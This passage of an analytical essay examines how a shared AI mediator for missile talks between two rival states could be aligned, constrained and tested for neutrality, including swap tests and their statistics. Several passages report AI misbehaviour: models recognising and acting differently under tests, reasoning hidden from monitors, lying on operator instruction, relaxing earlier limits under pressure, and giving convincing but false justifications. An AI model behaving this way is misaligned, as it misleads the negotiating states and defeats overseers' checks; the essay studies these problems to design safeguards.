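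Stulberg's argument is especially strong for a shared AI, because B would be foolish to reveal its minimum terms to a system that had already decided how many missiles B ought to have. But it works best for a mediator who can stay out of the substance of the negotiation, which Hale and Gratch's AI didn't do. A slight preference for intrusive inspections also matters more in a popular model, which could affect dozens of treaties in a year, than in a human mediator, who affects a few in her career.

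A reasonable compromise would be to hold the AI responsible for what it contributes. If A and B have already agreed on X, the AI can write it up. If the AI proposes X itself, it should tell both governments that W, Y and Z are also feasible and explain why it chose X. This would stop the AI from presenting its own suggestion as the states' idea, without making it a judge of fairness. People outside the talks would still depend on the two governments to protect them.

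### What can a procedure do about unequal power?

Suppose A tells B that it will accept X or nothing. A has told the AI in confidence that this is a bluff and that it would rather have Y than no treaty. For B, X is worth 1 and no treaty is worth 0, so B prepares to sign. The AI can't reveal or even hint at the bluff, and if it urged A to offer more, it would be taking B's side. So the confidentiality that makes the procedure trustworthy also protects the stronger state's bluff.

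A rule agreed in advance could help a little. It could require the AI to show both delegations every feasible package, then wait two weeks before either could sign. B would at least see Y and have time to ask for it. A could still refuse, and B wouldn't know whether A was bluffing.

Procedures are better at correcting unequal knowledge. The United Nations expects mediators to strengthen the parties' ability to negotiate where necessary, and a shared AI could do this at little expense by giving both delegations the same legal analysis, translations and forecasts. A could hardly call identical help favouritism, although it might still object to losing its advantage.

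The talks can also change who is stronger. The United Nations warns that a mediation process affects the balance of power simply by existing. Even when the drafting is even-handed, talks help whichever state gains from delay. A and B would have to negotiate any limits on arming during the talks, and A would again have more bargaining power. If A can do without an agreement and B can't, A can also insist on a procedure that suits it, including the timetable, the agenda and the starting text.

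Even a fully informed B, with good lawyers and plenty of time, might have to sign X if A really would walk away. The United Nations says a mediator may withdraw if the parties are negotiating in bad faith, if the emerging deal conflicts with international legal obligations, or if outsiders are manipulating the process. A hard bargain that B fully understands needn't involve any of these. An AI whose only target is a fair procedure would have to count B's signature on X as a success, just as it would a signature on Y.

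## Should the AI answer to a standard outside both states' wishes?

An AI that treats any agreement between the two states as a success will also approve treaties that harm third parties. In August 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union signed a non-aggression treaty with a secret protocol that divided Poland between them. Both governments approved the text, both expected to gain, and neither had forced the other to sign. An AI that followed joint instructions, pursued joint gains or ran a fair procedure would have had no grounds to object. Poland's interests would have counted only if the AI also answered to a standard that didn't depend on what the two governments wanted.

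Rivals can often settle a dispute most easily by making a third party bear the losses, and an AI that is good at finding agreements will also be good at finding agreements of this kind. To prevent them, its designers could have it apply existing international law, or a moral test of what everyone affected could accept. They could also let it obey the two states on almost everything but give it a short list of hard limits, things it won't do even if both states tell it to.

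### A treaty that moves the missiles

Suppose C is a small country on the far side of B. While drafting, the AI finds another package, V, under which B moves its surplus launchers away from A and places them along its border with C. The payoffs for V and for C are invented, like the earlier ones:

| Outcome | Worth to A | Worth to B | Worth to C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| W: low ceiling, scheduled visits | 1 | 6.5 | 2 |
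| X: high ceiling, short-notice visits | 12 | 1 | −1 |
| Y: low ceiling, short-notice visits | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Z: middle ceiling, mixed visits | 5.5 | 5.5 | 1 |
| V: launchers moved towards C | 8 | 6 | −10 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 | 0 |

V is better than Y and Z for both A and B. The utilitarian rule and Nash's rule now pick V, and the other two bargaining rules pick lotteries that give V a probability of about three in four. C's loss of 10 doesn't affect any of these results, because the rules count only A and B.

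Something similar nearly happened in 1986, when American and Soviet leaders came close to a deal to remove Soviet medium-range missiles from Europe but leave a hundred warheads in Asia. Japan objected, and the treaty the two countries signed the next year eliminated the missiles everywhere. Japan had a powerful ally in the talks, but C may not.

### What would international law rule out?

*Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (Kolt, Caputo and colleagues, 2026) surveys research on designing AI systems to follow legal rules, principles and methods. Its main argument for using law is that democracies make laws through public and accountable institutions, while companies write most of the rules for their own models with little public scrutiny. The paper describes legal alignment as a "lower bound" that other approaches to alignment should supplement.

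That lower bound would be very low for A and B. International law would rule out a pact like the one made in 1939, because the United Nations Charter forbids states from using force against another state's territory. But it would probably allow V. In Nicaragua v. United States (1986), the International Court of Justice held that international law limits a state's armaments only through rules that the state has accepted. Unless B has promised otherwise, it can put launchers almost anywhere on its own soil. For the same reason, W, X, Y and Z are all lawful, so the law gives the AI no reason to choose one over another.

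The AI could turn to fairness where the law gives no answer, as states can already ask human judges to do. Under Article 38(2) of its Statute, the International Court of Justice may decide a case *ex aequo et bono* (according to what is fair and good) if the parties agree, and may then disregard legal rules. The Court has never used this power, as Pham notes in *Ex Aequo et Bono*, but it does apply fairness within the law. In a dispute over the North Sea continental shelf, for instance, it rejected the method of drawing boundaries that Denmark and the Netherlands said was obligatory, and relied on equitable principles instead.

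Pham suggests that states avoid this option because asking for fairness can make their legal case look weak, and keeping to the law is better for their reputation. In an earlier case about customs-free zones, Switzerland insisted on a decision based on its existing rights, and the Court's predecessor agreed by a narrow majority. States have occasionally chosen fairness elsewhere. In 1938, after Bolivia and Paraguay fought a war over the Chaco region, arbitrators acting for six American presidents settled the border on this basis. Still, if no pair of governments has trusted the Court with this power in eighty years, few are likely to trust an AI with it. They might be a little more willing if the AI could only propose terms.

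### What everyone affected could accept

*Contractualism* is a family of moral theories that base right and wrong on what people could agree to. In T. M. Scanlon's version, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an act is wrong if it would break any set of principles that "no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement". Under this test, each person's complaint matters, so a large enough gain for A and B doesn't automatically outweigh C's loss. Darwall, in *Contractualism, Root and Branch*, quotes Scanlon's point that a person could reasonably reject an argument that gave his well-being no weight. The case for V is such an argument because it gives C's well-being no weight.

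Much depends on what "reasonably" means. Suppose a fourth country, D, sells missile parts to A and would lose money under any treaty with a low ceiling. If every affected state had to gain, D could block Y. A contractualist can reply that lost sales are a weaker complaint than the danger of an arms race. That seems right, but somebody has to compare the complaints, and that will be harder when one is about a lost port or a holy site.

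*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) applies contractualism to AI. It argues that the people affected by each kind of AI system should negotiate standards for it according to its role, and that its developers should be able to justify those standards to each of them on grounds that none could reasonably reject. It opposes building an AI to maximise everyone's combined preferences, partly because people may never agree on one scale for comparing those preferences. The people affected by a shared mediator would include C's people.

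If the parties can't agree, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the AI could follow norms the parties would hypothetically accept. They also think it would be "no great loss" for each party to run its own AI, but only where the systems do little harm to anyone else. Where the harm is substantial, they warn that disagreement could lead to destructive conflict or let some operators gain at others' expense. Missile talks clearly belong in this second group, because if A and B gave up on a shared AI and used separate ones, C could still end up with the launchers on its border.

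### Simulating the states that aren't in the room

Bringing together everyone whom a treaty affects would take years. Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, propose that an AI should approximate the agreement those people would reach, and put in more effort when accuracy matters more. In an ordinary case, or one with low stakes, it can apply a familiar rule. In an unusual case with higher stakes, it simulates a bargain:

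1. It lists everyone involved.
2. It lists the possible actions, including ones that nobody has suggested.
3. It imagines a negotiation in which all of them are present, with perfect information and unlimited time.
4. It adopts whatever they would agree to.

Levine and colleagues suggest measuring how good an arrangement *x* is by extending Nash's product to all *N* parties:

Δ*u*₁(*x*) × Δ*u*₂(*x*) × … × Δ*u*ₙ(*x*)

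where Δ*uᵢ*(*x*) is party *i*'s gain compared with not cooperating. The AI should choose the method with the highest expected product after subtracting the cost of using that method. With C included, Y scores 7 × 5 × 2 = 70, Z scores 30.25 and W scores 13. V and X are out because they leave C worse off than no treaty.

The AI has to exclude such packages before it multiplies the states' gains. If V left two neighbours worse off by 10 each, its product would be 8 × 6 × (−10) × (−10) = 4,800, and the package that harmed the most states would win. Levine and colleagues define a contract as something that leaves every party better off, which avoids this problem, but a programmer who copied only the formula could miss that condition.

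They tested the idea on four models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1, with 240 short stories about AI agents tempted to break a rule. In one, an agent needs a protected file and can't reach the colleague who owns it. In the 120 hard stories, breaking the rule did little harm and benefited everyone, including the person the rule protected. In the 120 easy ones, it did more harm and benefited only the rule-breaker. The models had to answer yes or no.

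All four were nearly perfect on the easy stories. On the hard ones, models often got the answer wrong when told to follow rules. They were nearly always right when told to simulate a bargain, but wrote much longer responses. Letting the model choose its method gave results in between, and helped the smallest model, o4-mini, most.

This is weak evidence that an AI could protect C. Levine and colleagues decided which answers were correct by asking what would benefit everyone, and their bargaining prompt told the models to maximise that benefit and set aside other moral ideas. The high scores therefore mainly show that the models could follow this instruction. Also, breaking the rule was the right answer in every hard story, and no story involved two states with reasons to mislead the AI.

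A simulated negotiation could even hurt C. The AI might conclude that C would accept V in return for generous aid when C's real government would refuse any amount. Levine and colleagues themselves rank actual bargaining closest to the ideal, and consider it especially important in new situations where several parties need a definite agreement. A treaty like V is such a situation, so someone should ask C whether it would accept.

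The AI couldn't ask C directly without revealing confidential talks. But it could tell A and B that V would harm C, and decline to draft V until they had consulted C's government. Even an inaccurate simulation would be useful for this, because it would only have to show that C had something to lose.

### Who writes the standard, and who interprets it?

Rivals often disagree about the standard as much as about the treaty. Suppose most people in one of B's provinces want to join A. A cites their right to self-determination, and B cites its territorial integrity. International law recognises both principles, so an AI told to follow the law would have to decide which prevails, and that could determine who gets the province. The United Nations warns its mediators that the parties to a conflict may be subject to different laws or understand the same law differently. For example, A may have ratified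 a ban on a weapon that B still uses.

Kolt and colleagues list several choices that designers of a law-following AI would have to make, including which country's law applies, which areas of law count, and whether to interpret a rule by its wording or its purpose. Each choice could favour one side. The argument from democratic law-making is also weaker between states, because many of the governments that negotiate treaties aren't democratic, and powerful governments usually have more influence over the terms. A better argument for holding A and B to a treaty is that both ratified it.

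Someone also has to interpret the standard in each new case. *Treaty-Following AI* (Maas and Olasunkanmi, 2025) warns that an AI might adopt legal readings that suit its principal and then give convincing but false reasons for them. If each state had its own AI, the two systems could reach opposite readings of the same treaty. A shared AI would produce only one reading, but the state that disliked it would suspect bias. The paper suggests that states could test such systems until they found the readings acceptable, or set up a special body to settle disputes over interpretation.

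An outside body would also help with a problem that *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) raises: AI systems that help make law may shape the rules that govern them. A treaty that the shared AI drafts becomes law between A and B. If the AI writes a vague clause on inspections and later has to apply it, the vagueness gives it more discretion. This could happen without the AI intending it, because it is easier to get both states to sign vague clauses.

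### A state that expects to lose can stay away

Even a clear and well-justified standard is useless if one of the states refuses to use the AI. Suppose the standard requires the fewest missiles, which permits W and Y. If A thinks the AI is equally likely to propose either, the expected value to A is (1 + 7)/2 = 4. If A could get a treaty worth 5 through ordinary diplomacy, it will decline to share the AI, whatever it thinks of the standard.

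States have rejected the authority of courts that ruled against them. After the International Court of Justice ruled in 1984 that it could hear Nicaragua's case, the United States stopped taking part and withdrew its general acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that developers would likewise all have incentives not to build an AI that was equally benevolent to everyone.

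This is also a serious problem for C, because the standard protects C only while A and B both use the AI, and they can always agree on V without the AI. A demanding standard might therefore protect C less than a modest one that both states would tolerate.

A and B have some reason to accept a constraint. The United Nations advises that an agreement consistent with international law has more legitimacy and more outside support for carrying it out. If C and its friends could see that the AI had refused to draft terms like V, they might be less likely to oppose the treaty or start arming in response. But this benefit probably wouldn't persuade a government to give up something it considered vital.

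### A short list of hard limits

A few hard limits would require much less agreement than a complete standard. A and B wouldn't have to agree on what a fair treaty is, or even on why each limit is there. Commercial developers already put some fixed rules above their customers' instructions. Similarly, the United Nations bars its human mediators from endorsing a peace agreement that grants an amnesty (protection from prosecution) for genocide, crimes against humanity, war crimes or gross violations of human rights, though they may consider amnesties for offences such as treason or rebellion.

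This rule is fairly new. *Rule-of-Law Tools for Post-Conflict States* (OHCHR, 2009), a guide from the UN human rights office, acknowledges that UN mediators sometimes encouraged broad amnesties in the past to end wars, but argues that such amnesties have often failed. The 1999 Lomé agreement in Sierra Leone included one, but the fighting and atrocities continued. In the same year, many people feared that indicting Slobodan Milošević would prolong the Kosovo conflict, yet he agreed to withdraw his forces soon afterwards. These examples show that peace doesn't always require an amnesty, but not how often refusing one prolongs a war.

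The legal basis for the rule is also disputed. *Amnesty* (2020), published by HD, a Geneva organisation that mediates in armed conflicts, says that no treaty or customary law explicitly forbids these amnesties, and that courts can't try everyone who took part in mass violence. OHCHR considers them inconsistent with states' obligations under several widely ratified treaties, but says only that they may conflict with customary law.

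UN mediators can follow the rule despite this dispute, because it restricts only what they endorse and leaves the parties free to sign what they like. At Lomé, the UN's representative signed with a reservation saying that the amnesty didn't cover the gravest crimes, and the two sides still had their agreement. A shared AI could likewise refuse to draft or recommend a forbidden clause and explain why, leaving A and B to write it themselves. This wouldn't stop two determined governments, but they would lose the AI's help and its apparent approval.

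The designers could take their list from *peremptory norms*, the rules of international law that states can't set aside by agreement. Orakhelashvili's *Immunity, Derogation and the ILC* traces this definition to the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties. In 2022 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed a set of conclusions on these norms that includes a non-exhaustive list of examples, among them the bans on aggression, genocide, slavery and torture.

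Even this short list met objections. In a United Nations debate, Bulgaria's representative wanted a more detailed analysis of it. Another speaker feared that the conclusions might let a state ignore Security Council resolutions by claiming that the resolutions broke a peremptory norm. At another UN meeting, Hungary's representative complained that there was no guidance on reviewing the norms, although their content could change over the decades. These objections are much narrower than a dispute about what makes a treaty fair, and none amounts to a defence of genocide or slavery. Applying the norms will cause more trouble, since A and B could both condemn aggression and each accuse the other of it.

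Limits that describe specific actions would leave less to argue about. The rule "Never draft a secret clause about another state's territory" would have covered the 1939 protocol, and the AI could follow it without deciding who the aggressor was. Maas and Olasunkanmi propose a similar limit for AI agents that work for a single state. The agent would obey its government unless an instruction would breach a treaty that the government had accepted and designated for this purpose. A and B could designate a treaty for their shared AI in the same way. The Geneva Conventions on the treatment of prisoners, the wounded and civilians in war would be a natural choice, because every state has ratified them.

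None of these limits would stop V, since moving launchers within B is neither aggression nor a secret clause about C's territory. A and B would have to add a limit for cases like C's, such as a rule that the AI won't draft terms that move weapons towards another state without that state's consent. A and B each have a selfish reason to agree. If B and C later used the same AI to negotiate with each other, it might suit them to move the launchers back towards A.

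That reason will seem weaker once V is under discussion, and A and B could then remove the limit with a joint instruction. They could prevent this by putting the limit in a treaty with C, so that changing it would need C's consent. B would probably accept this only if the wording were narrow, because it wouldn't want C to have a veto over every launcher it moves.

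## What would neutral behaviour require, and how could both states test it?

Whichever target A and B choose, each will suspect that the AI favours the other, and a developer's promise of neutrality won't reassure them. Hale and Gratch told their AI mediator to be neutral, and it still proposed who should pay for the shipping. Designers would have to define neutrality as specific conduct that both governments can check.

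A neutral AI would have no preference about which state does better, while an impartial one would apply the same rule to both. Nobody can yet reliably read an AI's preferences from its internals, so in practice A and B would mostly specify and test impartial conduct.

### Six rules of conduct

| Rule | In the missile talks | What a state could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same facts for both | If the AI tells A that a sensor misses one launcher in ten, it also tells B | Each factual claim in its own conversations, against a file both states can read |
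| Equal effort | The AI spends as much computing time on B's private questions as on A's | Usage records |
| One rule for refusals | If the AI won't help A disguise a loophole, it won't help B disguise one | Its answers to matching requests from each side |
| An open method | The AI explains what rule led it to propose Y | Whether the rule really leads to Y |
| No covert persuasion | Both states get the same forecast of what follows if the talks fail | The forecasts, but not much else |
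| Changes only by joint consent | Neither state nor the developer can edit the AI's software or instructions alone | A digital fingerprint of the software, which changes after any edit |

The rule about facts applies only to the AI's own research, since it has to keep secret what each state confides. A could search its transcripts for any claim that came from neither the common file nor A's own papers. But A couldn't see whether B had received something extra, and B would have little reason to report it. To compare the two sets of transcripts, the states would need an inspector they both trust, or software on a machine neither controls.

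Covert persuasion is the hardest item to define, because mediators are supposed to persuade people. One possible test is whether an argument would still work if the delegation knew why the AI was using it. A true warning about ageing missile fuel would pass. An invented deadline would fail, and so would holding back an awkward clause until the fourteenth hour of a session.

Persuasion is also difficult to measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, describes a test of the model's ability to run online influence campaigns. A version without safeguards scored in the range Anthropic associates with harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the people the model tried to influence were simulated.

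The same document gives A and B a reason to insist on joint control of the AI's instructions. Mythos 5.1 was more willing than other recent Claude models to lie when its operator's instructions called for it and the harm seemed low to the model. If B could edit the instructions without A's consent, it might get the AI to tell A small lies.

### Where the rules conflict

Equal effort can help the better-prepared state more. Suppose the AI spends 100 hours on each government's questions. A has fifty analysts working on the draft, who send precise questions and can use the answers the same day. B has three, and the AI spends half of B's hours explaining what the draft means. To bring both delegations to the same level of understanding, the AI might need 150 hours for B and 50 for A, which A would call favouritism. The states could agree that explaining the draft doesn't count towards anyone's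 hours, and that the AI divides its time equally on everything else.

A true finding can also favour one side. If the AI discovers undeclared launchers in B, reporting them helps A. Keeping quiet to seem balanced would help B, so the impartial rule is to report any violation that meets a fixed standard of evidence, whichever state committed it.

Training an AI not to show bias could make it worse at this. Anthropic tested Mythos 5.1 on a social bias benchmark that asks, for example, which of two book-club organisers, aged 78 and 22, is forgetful. In some versions, the text makes the answer clear. When the correct answer in those versions confirmed a stereotype, the model was very slightly more likely to say that nobody could tell. An AI trained hard not to favour A might similarly hesitate to report B's launchers because everyone already suspected B.

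Even a uniform standard of evidence can affect the two states differently. Suppose satellites detect 80% of violations in B's deserts and 20% in A's forests. If each state commits ten violations, the AI will report about eight by B and two by A. It should therefore publish its detection rates with its findings, so that nobody concludes from the counts alone that B committed more violations.

Openness conflicts with confidentiality. If the AI explains that it dropped Z because B would have refused it, A learns something about B's minimum terms. The AI can publish its rule without revealing the scores it used, but then neither government can easily check the result.

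If changes to the system require joint consent, B could veto the repair of a flaw that lets it read A's files. The states could therefore let either one suspend the affected part of the system immediately, while still requiring both to approve the new version.

### How the swap test works

The *swap test* gives an AI the same dispute twice, with the parties' names exchanged, to see whether its conduct changes. In the original version of the missile dispute, the state called A has more missiles. In the swapped version the state called B does, and everything else stays the same. If the AI proposes Y in the original and Z in the swapped version, the state with more missiles gets 7 when it is called A and 5.5 when it is called B, so the pair of proposals favours the name A.

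Testers have to compare the two versions. If they only counted how often A got the better terms, they could confuse a preference for A with a preference for the state with more missiles.

Suppose the testers find 200 pairs in which the two proposals differ, and the party named A does better in 118 of them. With an even-handed AI, each difference would be equally likely to go either way, so the expected number is 100. The standard deviation is

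√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1

so 118 is about 2.5 standard deviations too high. An even-handed AI would produce a result at least this uneven, in either direction, about 1% of the time. That is strong evidence of a bias, but it says little about its size. The 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 52% to 66%.

A small bias takes far more pairs to find. The number needed to detect a true rate *p* is roughly

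*n* = (1.96 × 0.5 + 0.84 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)))² / (*p* − 0.5)²

The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting the bias if it exists (its *power*). For a true rate of 52%, the formula gives about 1.4² / 0.02², or 4,900.

| True rate at which pairs favour A | Pairs needed |
| --- | --- |
| 60% | 190 |
| 55% | 780 |
| 52% | 4,900 |
| 51% | 19,600 |

With only 200 pairs, testers would detect a true rate of 52% about 7% of the time, so a small test that finds no bias is weak evidence of neutrality. Even an exact tie at 100 each would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 43% to 57%.

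Deciding in A's favour 52% of the time might not matter in one treaty. But if the AI also settles a thousand minor points a year, such as whose bases the inspectors visit first, it would decide about 520 for A and about 480 for B.

The arithmetic holds only if the pairs are independent. If the testers wrote only twenty disputes and ran each ten times, all ten results for a dispute could favour the same state, and 118 out of 200 would be unremarkable even for a neutral AI. The states should also measure how much each party gains. If A gains 0.1 in each of its 118 pairs and B gains 1 in each of its 82, the count suggests a bias towards A even though B has received about seven times as much.

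Both governments would need to agree on the number of pairs before the test starts. Otherwise, a state could wait for a run of uneven results, stop the test and claim to have found bias. Each government might write half the disputes, since each knows best where it expects unfair treatment.

### Swapping the names of real countries

The test has to use the states' real names, because a model may well have strong associations with real countries that it doesn't have with "A" and "B". Researchers have found, for example, that some models' answers about who owns a disputed territory depend on the language of the question. A and B should therefore swap both their names and the languages of their briefs.

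Using real names can make a test unrealistic, though. If a test gives Georgia thousands of nuclear warheads and Russia none, the AI might respond to the obvious falsehood instead of the dispute, or infer that it is being tested. Invented disputes about minor matters, such as fishing licences or radio frequencies, are more believable but less like the talks the governments care about.

A different result after the swap isn't always a sign of bias. If one country really has broken three arms treaties, an AI could reasonably want stronger inspections there. The testers could write that record into the brief and swap it along with the missiles. Any remaining difference would be harder to defend, though the AI could still be drawing on facts the brief left out.

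### What developers have measured so far

Anthropic runs the nearest thing to a large swap test in regular use, though it covers politics rather than diplomacy. It uses 1,350 pairs of prompts that take opposing ideological positions, across 150 topics and nine kinds of task. For instance, one prompt might ask for a funny story supporting a policy and its partner for a funny story against it. Another Claude model grades whether the tested model answered both with similar depth and quality, whether the answers acknowledge other views, and whether the model refused.

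Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3% for even-handedness without any special instructions, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. It refused 2.1% of the requests, down from 5.1%. The improvement came mostly from humorous stories and from requests to argue the user into a position. The newest figure is 99%, for Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. It comes from Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026), as reported in *Anthropic's 99% Even-Handedness Score and a 36-Pair Mirror-Prompt Test Beside It* (2026), an article from The Stochastic Parrot, a machine-run news site.

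These good results suggest that developers can train a model to put similar effort into requests from opposing sides. But a state would also want to know which side the uneven pairs favoured. At 98.3%, roughly 23 of the 1,350 pairs would be uneven. If about half favoured each side, A and B could probably accept that, but if all 23 favoured the same side, the model would have a clear bias that the score doesn't show. The test also doesn't measure which side gets better terms, because it doesn't involve negotiation.

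The choice of grader also matters, because a Claude model grading another Claude model might share its blind spots. The Stochastic Parrot ran its own test of 36 pairs with graders from other developers. One grader judged Sonnet 5.5 even-handed on all 36 pairs and Haiku 5.5 on 34, while the other judged each model even-handed on 35. With so few pairs, the confidence intervals ranged from 82% to 100%.

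Repeating a single pair many times can reveal a problem that doesn't show in the overall score. In the same test, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna declined a request for an email involving a Republican neighbour in seven of ten attempts, and the Democratic version in one of ten. A and B could use their own models as graders and repeat every pair on which the graders disagreed. They often wouldn't need a grader for treaty terms, since anyone can count missiles and inspections.

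### Biases that have nothing to do with names

An AI that always proposed giving the state with more missiles nearly everything it wants would pass the swap test, because exchanging the states' names wouldn't change its proposals.

The swap test would also miss a bias towards the status quo. Suppose A holds a disputed island, B wants it back, and the AI tends to leave territory with whoever holds it. In the swapped version, B holds the island and the AI leaves it with B. The AI favours the holder both times, but in the real dispute only A benefits. The AI might also favour whichever side sends the longer brief, or favour intrusive inspections because its training texts praise them. Each of these biases would help the same state every time.

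To find such leanings, testers have to change one feature of the dispute at a time. They could keep the names fixed and change who holds the island, which delegation briefs the AI first, or whether the existing inspections are light or heavy. This only works for features that somebody thinks to test. The states must also decide which features should matter and how much, because a test can only show how much weight the AI gives them. Many people would say, for example, that forty years of peaceful possession should count for something.

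Testing one conversation at a time is also a weak test for talks that last months. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier in a conversation. Those tests concerned harmful requests, but a persistent delegation might weaken a rule about one-sided help in the same way. Testers should therefore run some disputes over hundreds of messages with one side much pushier than the other, then repeat them with the roles swapped.

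### An AI that knows it is being tested

Both governments also need the AI to behave the same way after the test as during it. Nolan (2025) reported in *‘I think you’re testing me’* that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that researchers were testing it and sometimes told them so. More recently, the evaluation group Apollo Research found signs of this awareness in 41.1% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, according to the news site Forkast. The system card for its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reported even more signs of this awareness, in a passage that the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted in November 2026.

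An AI that recognises a test may behave differently in it, which would make the results misleading. Suppose an AI normally favours A in 59% of pairs, but recognises 41% of the test pairs and is perfectly even-handed in those. The testers would measure a rate of about 55%, and they would need around 700 pairs instead of 240 to detect the bias. If the AI recognised every test, no number of pairs would be enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) acknowledges that finding no failures in its tests doesn't show that a model is reliable elsewhere.

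Reading the model's written reasoning may help less than it used to. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for an Anthropic team that studies how models work internally, warns that models may now do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Lindsey wants more monitoring of a model's *activations*, the numbers it computes as it works. A and B could try this on an open-weight model that they run themselves, but with a commercial model they would depend on the developer for access.

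Most of what a mediator does ends up in drafts and messages, which makes its behaviour easier to check. Forkast reports that GPT-6 Astra was easier than GPT-5.6 Sol to monitor from its actions alone, even though Astra's reasoning was harder to follow. The states could also test the AI during real talks. Software could copy a genuine request about who pays the inspectors, swap the countries' names, send it to a second copy of the AI, and compare the answers. For small points like this, the software could also replace the names with random labels, so that the AI never learned which state would pay. This would fail for larger questions, where the countries could be identified from the geography.

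Giving the AI an impartial character might not solve these problems. Lindsey writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. An AI that had learned fairness from stories about neighbours and business partners might not apply it when two governments were accusing each other of preparing a missile attack.

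The evidence is more encouraging for faults that researchers can measure. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents designed training to reduce ten known problems, including deception and telling users what they want to hear. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't trained against, in long simulated conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times larger. They beat the methods of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. If A and B built a good benchmark for favouritism, developers could probably train much of it away. But A and B would have to think of the status quo leaning to include it in the benchmark.

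### Which targets can a suspicious state check?

Testing an AI's general conduct would matter less if each government could check the decisions that affected it. How much a government could check depends on what the AI is aligned to.

| Target | What a state could check in a single case | What it would still have to trust |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Joint instructions | Whether both states approved the text the AI acted on | The AI's reading of vague wording |
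| Joint gains, by a fixed formula | Whether the formula gives the proposed treaty | The other state's scores |
| A fair procedure | Whether the AI took every step in the agreed order | The content of the first draft |
| A broad standard, such as fairness or peace | Whether the AI's reasons are consistent and its facts correct | Its judgement of what matters most |
| A short list of hard limits | Whether a draft contains a forbidden clause | The AI's reading of borderline clauses |

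Both states could check whether the AI followed Nash's rule, for example. Before the talks, each government could seal its scores and give the other a digital fingerprint of them, which would expose any later change. The system's operator could then use a *zero-knowledge proof* to show that the rule, applied to the sealed scores, leads to Y. This is a cryptographic method for proving that a calculation is correct without revealing the numbers in it. If the rule led to Z instead, the proof would fail, and one such failure would be enough to show that something was wrong. Neither the fingerprints nor the proof would show that B's scores were honest.

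Both states could check the record of the procedure to confirm that the AI showed each draft to both of them at the same time and waited the agreed two weeks. This would not show whether the drafts were neutral, since an AI could follow every step and still begin with a text that steered the talks towards X. To address this, the governments could replace the AI's first draft with their own opening texts, as in the double run described earlier, or use swap tests on the drafting alone.

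With a broad standard, A has no calculation to repeat. If the AI recommends W because it is best for peace, A can ask for its reasons, but *Treaty-Following AI* warned that such reasons might be convincing and false. Two honest experts could also disagree about W. A would therefore need to judge the AI on its record over many cases, but rival states may sign only one major missile treaty in a decade. Most of the evidence would have to come from thousands of invented disputes, and the AI might realise that nothing was at stake in them.

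The states could make a broad standard easier to check by replacing parts of it with measurements. For example, they might replace "best for civilians" with the number of people living within fifty kilometres of a launcher. Both governments could count them, but the AI would then prefer a treaty that moved launchers into empty country near a border, even if that shortened the warning time for everyone else. Kydd's work on biased mediators suggests that a state may doubt even a true warning from an AI that wants peace above all. The state could verify a formula's answer without trusting the AI's motives, which is another reason to accept a measure that sometimes favours a worse treaty.
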